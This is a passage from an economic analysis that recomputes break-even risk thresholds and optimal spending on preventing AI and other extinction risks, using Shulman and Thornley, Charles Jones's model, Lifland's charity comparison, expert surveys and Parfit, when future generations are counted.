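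That objection is weaker when the danger is extinction, because a measure against extinction protects old and young together and nobody has to choose whom to save. Age weights still affect the measure's total value, but they do not divert help from one age group to another.

The monetary value of a life-year is harder to settle. Shulman and Thornley value the same 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of global catastrophe at $646 billion using $7 million per American life, and at $412 billion using $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted for health). The two methods would give the same total at about $157,000 per quality-adjusted life-year. Shulman and Thornley say that more principled estimates are higher than the figures health systems commonly use, such as $50,000. A lower value per life-year reduces the present-only stakes and the added stakes in the same proportion,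 so it raises the break-even probability without changing the multiplier.

Discounting within each life narrows the gap in value between a newborn's life and an average living person's. Economists who calculate values per life-year usually give later years less weight, and Kniesner and Viscusi discount them at 3 percent a year. At that rate, a newborn's 75 years count as 29.7 and an average living person's remaining 40 count as 23.1, so the newborn's life is worth only 1.3 times as much.

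Over a 100-year horizon, the 12 billion births equal 1.46 times the present population, so the multiplier is 1 plus 1.46 times the relative value of a newborn's life. The table below compares the main options.

| Rule | Newborn's value relative to an average living person | Multiplier, 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wage-based values, with $6.1 million for everyone up to 18 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| One value for all ages | 1.0 | 2.5 |
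| Equal value per life-year, discounted at 3 percent | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Twice the adult value for everyone under 18 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Equal value per life-year, no discounting | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The first row uses $12 million for most adults and $9.4 million for people aged 62 and over. The fourth row doubles the value of everyone under 18. About 30 percent of living people are under 18, so the doubling also raises the average, and a newborn is worth 1.5 times an average living person rather than twice as much.

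Assigning the same value to every life, regardless of age, is the most sensible starting point, because it matches official practice and the evidence for valuing children's lives more highly is weak. Valuing every life-year equally is a reasonable alternative for people who think what matters is the total years of life lost to extinction. Switching to it lowers the break-even probability for a 100-year count by about a third.

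### If later generations are richer

People with higher incomes will generally pay more for safety, and agencies raise the value of a statistical life as real incomes grow. If incomes and the value of a statistical life both grow by 1.5 percent a year, the value for a person born in 2100 will be about $30 million in today's prices. Applying this growth rate to the births table raises the 100-year multiplier from 2.5 to 4.2.

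An analyst who did this would normally discount future benefits too. Shulman and Thornley report that the EPA uses annual discount rates of 2 and 3 percent. With 1.5 percent growth, those rates give multipliers of 2.2 and 1.8, so discounting at these rates would more than cancel the effect of higher incomes.

One reason not to raise the value at all is that richer people pay more for safety largely because they have less use for the money. Bostrom cites Hall and Jones, who point out that as societies grow richer, extra consumption soon adds little to well-being while extra years of life remain valuable.

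An illustrative calculation shows how much of the higher price reflects a better life. At $250,000, a year of life is worth about three times US output per person, so suppose it is worth three times a person's yearly consumption. Suppose also, as Jones does, that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Doubling consumption then raises the well-being in a year of life from 3 units to 3.5, or by 17 percent. But the amount the person would pay for that year rises 4.7-fold, because each dollar they give up matters only a quarter as much to them. On these assumptions, well-being in a year of life could never exceed 4 units, however much consumption grew. Even if every descendant reached that limit, the 100-year multiplier would rise only from 2.5 to just under 3.

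Giving more weight to richer descendants would also be inconsistent with how these estimates treat the living. Kniesner and Viscusi note that estimates of the value of a statistical life are much lower in the United Kingdom than in the United States, as are incomes. People in poor countries can afford to pay far less still. Using $10 million for everyone in a global estimate is a deliberate choice to ignore those differences. If a farmer in Malawi counts as much as a banker in New York today, the banker's great-grandchild should not count for more than the farmer because of a higher income.

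## Worked break-even calculations for each horizon

Shulman and Thornley set out every step of their cost-benefit calculation for the United States, so later generations are easy to add. They project that a ten-year package of government measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

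### The calculation for the United States

A global catastrophe, as defined here, kills at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one occurs. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

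Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the risk falls only at the end of the decade. They discount the benefit at 7 percent a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. The package still passes, even though both assumptions count against it.

The package would break even with a smaller risk reduction of about 0.06 points (0.1 × 400 ÷ 646). This figure includes benefits to Americans born after 2025, so it is not quite a present-only estimate. The benefit to Americans already alive is about $517 billion, which raises the break-even risk reduction to about 0.08 points.

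The multipliers apply only to extinction, in which every American would die instead of five in nine. Counting only the present generation, the value of a 0.1-point cut in risk therefore rises from $517 billion to about $940 billion. The table starts from that figure and assumes US births stay at 3.7 million a year.

| Americans counted | Multiplier | Value of a 0.1-point cut in extinction risk | Break-even risk reduction for $400 billion |
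|---|---|---|---|
| Alive today | 1.0 | $0.9 trillion | 0.043 points |
| Plus 50 years of births | 1.5 | $1.4 trillion | 0.028 points |
| Plus 100 years of births | 2.1 | $2.0 trillion | 0.020 points |
| Plus 200 years of births | 3.2 | $3.0 trillion | 0.013 points |

If the package cuts extinction risk by 0.1 points, it passes in every row, but a more expensive measure might not. Shulman and Thornley mention a hypothetical measure that costs $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut, and they judge it too expensive for the United States alone. If the catastrophe is extinction, that measure falls just short when only Americans alive today are counted and passes comfortably when the next 50 years of births are included.

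Other inputs matter as much as the horizon. With a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, which Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, every threshold in the table falls by a factor of about 2.5, a larger effect than adding a century of American births. They also think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. With all three changes, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

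The table discounts the cut in risk because it comes ten years after the spending, but it does not discount later births relative to earlier ones. If an agency applied its usual discount rates to each year's births, counting the next century would add very little. With no allowance for rising incomes, the century multiplier for the United States would be about 1.3 at 3 percent and less than 1.2 at 7 percent.

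Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of the $400 billion for AI safety and governance, and the same for nuclear risk. Most of the rest is for pandemics, and they argue that this part would pay for itself just by making pandemics like COVID-19 less likely. On the table's assumptions, if only living Americans count, spending $10 billion on AI breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 94,000. They use Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over a century, which is about 1 percent per decade if the risk is constant, so the $10 billion would need to remove only about a thousandth of one decade's risk.

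Counting future generations is unlikely to change whether spending on this scale breaks even, because the cost is so small relative to the stakes. It is more likely to change the result when a measure costs trillions.

### Spending 1 or 20 percent of world output

Suppose governments spend 1 percent of world output a year for ten years on preventing an AI catastrophe. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, notes that some versions of Jones's model justify spending that share even if future generations are given no weight. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the program would cost about $12 trillion over the ten years.

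The example values each life at $2 million. Output per person is about $15,000 a year worldwide, roughly a sixth of the US level. Scaling down the US values of $10 million and $14.2 million in proportion gives $1.7 million and $2.4 million, and $2 million lies between them. Everyone counts equally, rich or poor. The value is lower than in the American calculation because the people paying have average world incomes and so have less to spend on safety.

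With 8.2 billion people alive, the stakes are $16,400 trillion. The program costs 0.073 percent of that, so it breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.073 percentage points. If it removes half of the risk, the break-even probability of extinction doubles to about 0.15 percent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a program that costs 20 percent of world output for ten years, or $240 trillion.

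| People counted | Stakes | Break-even probability, 1 percent of output | Break-even probability, 20 percent of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive today | $16,400 trillion | 0.15% | 2.9% |
| Plus 50 years of births | $29,400 trillion | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| Plus 100 years of births | $40,400 trillion | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| Plus 200 years of births | $60,400 trillion | 0.04% | 0.8% |

The share of the risk removed is the least certain input. If the programs removed a tenth of the risk instead of half, every probability in the table would be five times as high. The 1 percent program would then break even at 0.7 percent if we count only people alive today, and at 0.3 percent if we also count a century of births.

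The value per life affects the thresholds in the same way. At $10 million per life, they would all be a fifth as high, and at $1 million they would double.

Timing has a smaller effect. The table assumes that the spending and the cut in risk happen at the same time. If the risk falls only at the end of the decade, discounting both costs and benefits raises the thresholds by about a sixth at 3 percent and by about two fifths at 7 percent.

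On Jones's assumption about the value of an extra dollar, giving up a fifth of consumption reduces welfare by 25 percent more than the dollar sum implies. Correcting for this as well raises the 20 percent program's four thresholds, in the last column, to 3.7, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 percent. The uncorrected figures are accurate enough for the comparisons below, given how uncertain the other inputs are.

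### When the added generations change the decision

Counting the first century of births lowers the break-even threshold by 59 percent of its present-only value. Counting the second century lowers it by another 13 percent of that value, and counting a third, with births still at 100 million a year, would lower it by about 7 percent more. Each new group changes the threshold less because it joins a larger total.

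For the 1 percent program, the break-even threshold is 0.06 percent with a 100-year horizon and 0.04 percent with a 200-year horizon. Few people can estimate the risk of extinction precisely enough to distinguish the two, so the exact horizon matters less than it might seem.

Counting future generations changes someone's decision only if their estimate of the risk lies between the new threshold and the old one. For the 1 percent program, with a century of births counted, that range is 0.06 to 0.15 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should support the program even if only living people count, and someone who puts it at 0.01 percent should reject it even with 200 years of births. For the 20 percent program, the range with a century of births is 1.2 to 2.9 percent. Counting 200 years of births lowers the bottom of the two ranges to 0.04 and 0.8 percent.

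These bands assume that both programs remove half the risk. People who agree on the size of the risk may disagree about how much of it a program would remove, and then later generations can matter even to someone whose risk estimate is far outside the band. For a person who puts the risk at 5 percent, the 20 percent program has to remove 29 percent of that risk to break even if only living people count, but 12 percent if a century of births is included. If this person expects the program to remove a fifth of the risk, it breaks even only when those births count. The 1 percent program would have to remove only 1.5 percent of the risk even if only living people count, so including later generations would rarely change the decision about it.

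### How the bands compare with current risk estimates

The risk estimates in the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues are above both bands. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarizes 1,321 answers to the survey's general question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2 percent and the median was 5 percent.

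Answers to the general question varied widely around the median. The middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent, while the band for the 20 percent program is less than two percentage points wide, so some researchers' answers are below both bands and many are far above them.

The question also covers more than extinction. People who lose control of their future to AI might go on living and having children, in which case the multipliers would not apply. A researcher who answered 5 percent and attributes half of that to extinction puts the risk of extinction at 2.5 percent, which is inside the band for the 20 percent program. The survey dates from 2023, so it predates most of the recent progress in AI.

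A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked experts in May and June 2026 to estimate the chance of a less extreme outcome, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. They gave separate estimates for two scenarios, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts.

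| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If we take these forecasts at face value, the 0.08 percent for 2030 with slow progress falls inside the band for the 1 percent program, and the 2 percent for 2100 with slow progress falls inside the band for the 20 percent program. The two forecasts of 1 percent also fall inside the band for the 20 percent program if the count extends to 200 years.

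But extinction is only one way for more than 10 percent of people to die, so the same experts should give it a lower probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of these catastrophes would be extinctions. The forecast for 2030 with slow progress becomes 0.02 percent, which is too low to justify either program on any horizon. With rapid progress, the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 become 1.25 and 2.5 percent. Neither forecast would justify the 20 percent program if we count only people alive today, but both would if we also count a century of births.

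The right forecast date also depends on how long the protection lasts. Ten years of spending that protects people only while it continues should be compared with the risk over those ten years. If the spending produces lasting knowledge about how to make AI safe, the forecast for 2100 is the better comparison.

Some researchers give much higher figures than either survey's median. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists several of their public estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date. These are individual opinions, and people with alarming views may be more likely to announce them. Anyone who accepts these estimates doesn't need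 to count future generations to support either program, provided it removes a reasonable share of the risk.

Kauk also put the survey's general question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but this agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk found that 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and concluded that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

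Counting the added generations is unlikely to change anyone's view of the 1 percent program unless they think extinction is very improbable or safety spending very ineffective. It matters more for the 20 percent program, because that program's band includes probabilities that many informed people find plausible.

### Comparing the cost with the best charities

All these calculations compare a measure's cost with the value that people or governments put on safety. A donor needs a different comparison, because the same money could save lives elsewhere, and the best charities save a life for a tiny fraction of $2 million. The forecaster Eli Lifland compared the two uses of money in 2022, counting only people alive at the time.

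For AI, Lifland started from a guess by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk by a relative 1 percent. Lifland assumed 30 years of this spending and a total risk of 10 percent. The $3 billion would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, saving on average 8 million of 8 billion people at $375 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, put the cost of saving a life through global health programs at about $4,500.

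On these numbers, AI safety is 12 times as cost-effective as global health, even with no weight on future people. Lifland did not consider this a clear win, because such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and concluded that strongly prioritizing extinction risk over global health may require caring about future people.

Readers raised several corrections, most of which weaken the present-only case. One concerned Lifland's separate range of $125 to $1,250 per life for work on extinction risks in general. That range came from a proposal about how much donors should be willing to pay for a given cut in risk, so it was not evidence that any project could achieve such a cut at that price.

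People alive today will gradually die of other causes, so a catastrophe late in the century would kill fewer of them. A further correction for this doubles the cost per present life saved if extinction happens in 2075. Counting everyone born by the end of 2124 makes this correction much smaller, because the number of people at stake then falls much more slowly.

The most damaging objection was that safety spending has diminishing returns. The first billion dollars may pay for the best opportunities, and one reader guessed that later donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less. Other critics thought the guess from 80,000 Hours was itself too optimistic.

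The table shows how much difference a century of births makes under several assumptions. The last two rows give Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion divided by the expected number of lives saved worldwide, assuming the catastrophe is extinction.

| Estimate | Cost per life saved, people alive today | Cost per life, with 100 years of births |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's AI estimate | $375 | $150 |
| The same, with returns 10 times lower | $3,750 | $1,500 |
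| The same, with returns 100 times lower | $37,500 | $15,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.5-point cut | $9,800 | $4,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.1-point cut | $49,000 | $20,000 |

With GiveWell's $4,500 per life as the standard, adding the next century changes the verdict in only one row, the package with a 0.5-point cut. It matters only when the cost per present life is between $4,500 and about $11,000. Counting 200 years raises the upper limit to about $16,600. These longer horizons multiply the lives saved per dollar by roughly two to four, but guesses about what a dollar of safety spending achieves differ by much more.

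Even the one reversal may not hold, because charities that prevent malaria mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If such a child would live another 65 years, the charity saves a year of life for about $69. The package with a 0.5-point cut costs $244 per life-year when only living people count, and $66 with the multiplier of 3.7 for life-years over a century, which is about the same as the charity. The children saved may also have children of their own, and counting them would favor the charity further.

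The charity standard only makes sense for sums that charities could use. At $4,500 per life, the $12 trillion program would have to do as much good as saving 2.7 billion people. If it removed half the risk, it would break even at a 65 percent probability of extinction when counting only people alive today, or 26 percent when also counting a century of births. But only about 64 million people die each year from all causes, including old age, so no charity could save 2.7 billion lives in a decade at any price. A donor with $10,000 can reasonably use GiveWell's figure, but governments deciding together whether to spend 1 percent of world output need to compare the program with what else taxpayers would buy with the money.

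## Charles Jones's model with one future generation added

The calculations so far tested whether a program of fixed size is worth its cost, while Jones asks how large the program should be. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount even for the pandemic, and he builds a model to find the right amount for AI.

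### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, a typical American divides a fixed income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The spending continues for one period, which is ten years in the baseline, and the risk arrives once, at the end of that period. The person chooses the spending x that maximizes

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c = y − x

Here y is income, c is consumption and u(c) is the well-being from consumption. δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V by 1 percent a year. Spending more leaves less to consume now but improves the chance of surviving to enjoy V.

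The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly money removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The first year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, the second lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money lowers it below 0.5 percent. If x is the share of income spent over the ten years, a year's GDP is x = 0.1, and α is 6.93.

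Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. He cuts this by a quarter, because someone with 40 years left today will have only 30 left when the risk arrives. After discounting, surviving is worth about 122 years of consumption.

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed:

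u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the well-being lost by giving up slightly more consumption. The right side is the resulting cut in risk, multiplied by the value of surviving. With the baseline values, and with an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much, the condition becomes

4.23 × (1 − x)² = 2^(10x)

The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122, and it is also the benefit, in dollars, of the first dollar spent on safety. The two sides are equal at x = 0.158, so Jones's baseline answer is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how his answer changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

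| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

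Making money more effective than in the baseline lowers the best amount, because a smaller sum then removes most of what money can remove.

### How the future generation enters

To include future people, Jones adds their value to V. He assumes a group equal in size to today's population, or about 65 years of projected births. Since he counts each newborn as two average adults, the stakes are 1 + 2 = 3 times as large. Jones considers this conservative because people born after a successful transition to advanced AI might be much richer and live much longer.

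Jones reports that spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Solving the formula with exactly triple the stakes gives 27.4 percent. The reported figure fits a multiplier of 3.67, apparently because he applies the one-quarter cut for the ten years of waiting to living people but not to newborns. That would be reasonable, since people born after the danger has passed lose no years to the wait.

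### Why spending rises less than the stakes

Tripling the stakes less than doubles the baseline spending, mainly because safety spending has diminishing returns. Each additional year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the remaining removable risk. When survival becomes three times as valuable, spending should rise until the last dollar removes a third as much risk as before, which takes another 1.6 years' GDP. Spread over ten years, that would raise spending from 15.8 to 31.7 percent of GDP a year. Spending rises only to 27.4 percent because giving up each extra dollar also hurts more as consumption falls.

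Because of the diminishing returns, tripling the stakes adds a roughly fixed number of percentage points to spending, so the proportional rise is larger when spending starts low. With an initial risk of 0.5 percent, tripling the stakes more than doubles spending, from 8.3 to about 20 percent.

The additional spending also reduces the risk only slightly. In Jones's results, including the future generation adds 13.7 percent of GDP a year to spending and lowers the remaining risk from 0.67 to 0.56 percent.

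Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the removable share of it from 0 to 100 percent. Spending a year's GDP removed between 0 and 99 percent of that share. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

| Result of the simulations | Only living people count | One future generation added | Only living people count, initial risk up to 10% |
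|---|---|---|---|
| Mean spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Adding one generation has almost as much effect as allowing a risk five times as high. Mean spending more than doubles here, unlike in the baseline, because spending in many runs is at or near zero before the generation is added. In about 18 percent of the runs, counting future people raises spending from zero to a positive amount.

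These figures have been stable across versions. The same results appear in Jones's January 2025 draft and in his slides from July and August. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the volume's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, put the chapter's baseline at around 16 percent. All of this work predates Jones's current job. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since June 30, 2026, according to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a later article.

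### The risk below which nothing is worth spending

The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's formula, the first dollar's benefit is proportional to the risk. It is $4.23 at a risk of 1 percent, so it falls to $1 at a risk of about 0.24 percent. Tripling the stakes lowers this threshold by two-thirds, to 0.08 percent.

Jones himself uses an approximation. He writes that spending should be zero if

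ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years in the period, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk. In the baseline, WTP is 60 percent of a year's GDP, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The threshold is then a third of the baseline risk, about 0.33 percent, or 0.11 percent with triple the stakes.

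The approximation changes the result at a risk of 0.1 percent, which Jones gives as an example of a case for spending nothing. When the future generation counts, some spending is worthwhile at that risk under the exact formula but not under the approximation. With a multiplier of 3.67 instead of 3, the threshold is 0.06 percent under the exact formula and 0.09 percent under the approximation, so some spending is worthwhile under both.

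### Ten years of spending priced as one

These results conflict with the model's own inputs. As Jones notes in his August slides, spending a year's GDP in the baseline lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's consumption is $56,000, more than twice as much. The baseline answer is still to give up more than one and a half years' income over the decade.

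The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income, which is why a year's GDP is x = 0.1. But he measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which gives 180 instead of the 18 it would be in ten-year units. The formula therefore counts one year of sacrifice when people make ten. In the condition for zero spending, the error is the factor T. People would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of it, which is worth 0.3 of a year's GDP to them.

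With matching units, the 4.23 in the exact formula becomes 0.42. At a 1 percent risk, the first dollar spent brings a benefit of 42 cents, so the best spending is zero when only living people count. The risk below which the best spending is zero is ten times as high as before, about 2.4 percent for living people alone and 0.8 percent when the future generation triples the stakes. Because a 1 percent risk lies between these thresholds, counting the future generation raises the best spending from zero to about 3 percent of GDP a year, or 5 percent with the multiplier of 3.67.

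The correction is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's figure of 15.8 percent is correct for a risk of 10 percent, and the correct figure for a risk of 5 percent is 8.3 percent. Someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate of 5 percent as the risk of extinction within the decade would still favor very large spending without counting anyone unborn. The simulations use the same uncorrected formula, so their mean spending is too high and their share of runs with zero spending is too low.

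Jones's simpler argument, that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, does not depend on the formula. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that sum is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. But it is the value of removing the whole risk, which no amount of spending can do in the baseline.

### Using projected births

Jones's future generation is a round number chosen for illustration. The table replaces it with projected births of 6.5 billion over 50 years, 12 billion over 100 years and 22 billion over 200 years, and keeps his assumption that each newborn is worth two average adults. The other inputs, including the 1 percent risk, are from his baseline.

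| People counted | Multiplier | Best spending, Jones's formula | Best spending, matching units | Zero-spending threshold, matching units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive today | 1.0 | 16% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Plus 50 years of births | 2.6 | 26% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Plus 100 years of births | 3.9 | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Plus 200 years of births | 6.4 | 35% | 11% | 0.4% |

Under Jones's formula, the budget is enormous in every row, and the choice of horizon changes it only moderately. With matching units, the horizon determines whether to spend anything and, if so, how much. Going from 100 to 200 years nearly doubles the best amount, because spending is still low enough that diminishing returns have little effect yet.

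If every life counts equally, regardless of age, the multipliers are the usual 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 for 50, 100 and 200 years of births. The thresholds with matching units are about 1.3, 1.0 and 0.6 percent. A 1 percent risk therefore justifies no spending with 50 years of births, about half a percent of GDP with 100 years, and 5 percent with 200 years. The 100-year case is so close to the threshold that a slightly lower birth projection would reduce the justified spending to zero.

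### How well money reduces the risk

Both economists who discussed the paper at National Bureau of Economic Research conferences questioned how spending would reduce the risk. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, compared Jones's rough calculation with the full model. In the rough calculation, Jones assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the probability of extinction by at least 0.01 percent of its value. With a 1 percent risk, this justifies spending about $1,000 per person. The full model's baseline is 16 percent of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

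The gap arises because spending reduces the risk far more in the full model. At the baseline optimum, 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.275 percent of its value, 27 times as much as in the rough version. Neither version's figure comes from data. In his July slides, Jones reached the same rough answer of 1.8 percent of income by assuming spending was ten times as effective and the risk a tenth as large.

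Lashkari also pointed out that the investment is less clear than it was in the pandemic, when people knew what they would give up by staying home and what staying home was meant to prevent. He suggested climate change as another comparison. Its probabilities are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete, and the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on mitigating and preventing it.

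Jones largely concedes the point about effectiveness. His July slides list the evidence on what mitigation spending achieves as an open question, and he simulates almost the full range of possibilities. He told Gilson that he could not give the exact amount to spend but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now." The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that worldwide spending on existential risk from AI in 2024 was a little over $100 million, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column. In August, Jones called it straightforward to justify $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of US GDP. With matching units, his baseline does not justify even that amount unless future people count.

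But the baseline is also pessimistic about how much spending lowers risk. On Jones's curve, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their package, at the same cost, to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. Their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The guess from 80,000 Hours that Lifland used implies that a dollar removes about 300 times as much risk as on Jones's curve, even after the curve is scaled up to Lifland's starting risk of 10 percent.

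The thresholds above also depend on the shape of Jones's curve, which is nearly straight at first, so the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion. If early money pays for unusually good opportunities, some spending is worthwhile at a much lower risk. Making the first dollars 20 times as effective would lower the present-only threshold from 2.4 to about 0.1 percent. That lower threshold would support a large increase over $100 million a year, but it would not by itself support spending several percent of GDP.

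Spending could also increase the risk. Replying to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper, one reader noted that many people in AI safety accuse others in the field of doing this, and feared that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. Jones's model leaves out this possibility because more spending never raises the risk on his curve. If a program did raise it, counting future generations would multiply the expected harm, just as it multiplies the benefit of a program that works.

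### Doubts about the risk and the value of survival

Jones's 1 percent risk rests partly on the survey of AI researchers, and Lashkari listed reasons to distrust the answers, including the framing of the questions. He quoted the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It says Jones assumes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would harm people, and argues that economists should first examine whether it would have an incentive to help or harm them. In Jones's model, a system with less reason to cause harm would mean a lower initial risk. Counting more people can offset a lower risk, but with matching units and a century of births, each worth two adults,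 a risk below 0.6 percent still justifies no spending.

Lashkari also asked what people should do if they cannot assign a single probability. One approach is to prepare for the worst probability that seems plausible. This does not necessarily favor spending more, because the worst case might be a high risk that money cannot reduce. The best amount to spend would then be zero, regardless of whose welfare is counted.

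Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly more but doubts that official values of life show what people will pay to prevent extinction. Those values come from settings such as car and airplane safety, where the people who pay get most of the protection. She tests this against asteroid defense, which protects everyone, as preventing extinction does. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, this implies around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses after his one-quarter cut.

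Using the lower value would raise every threshold in Jones's model tenfold. But Chevalier's figure describes how governments behave, and they may be spending too little. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. The budget shows no extra spending on future generations. An asteroid that killed everyone would prevent all later births, so a government that valued those births should spend more than the usual amount per living person, but the United States spends far less.

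Free-riding could explain part of the shortfall. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because countries can profit from developing it. If the United States accepted costly limits on AI, other countries might take more risks and undo some of the gain in safety.

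## Catastrophes that leave survivors

Jones's model, like the calculations before it, treats the catastrophe as extinction. Smaller catastrophes leave survivors who go on having children, so counting future births may add much less to the estimated loss.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people believe the bigger difference is between peace and the 99 percent war. But he believed the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would end human history near its beginning.

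Parfit's ranking depends on how far ahead we count. Suppose the 99 percent war happens today and leaves 82 million survivors. Their numbers grow by 3 percent a year, faster than the world's population has ever grown, with births at 4 percent of the population and deaths at 1 percent. Once yearly births return to their prewar number, they stay there. Over 100 years, the loss from the 99 percent war compared with peace is 18.1 billion people, including births that never happen, and extinction adds only another 2.1 billion. Over 200 years, the figures are 18.4 and 11.8 billion. Even with this very fast recovery, Parfit's ranking holds only if the count runs for more than about 270 years. Someone who stops counting after a century or two therefore agrees with the majority Parfit argued against.

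Parfit gives a second reason to treat extinction as uniquely bad, and it does not depend on the number of people. Extinction would also end science, the arts and moral progress, and he expected their highest achievements to come in future centuries. Someone who counts only the next few generations may still find extinction uniquely bad for this reason, but the multipliers do not measure this loss.

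### When 5 of 9 billion people die

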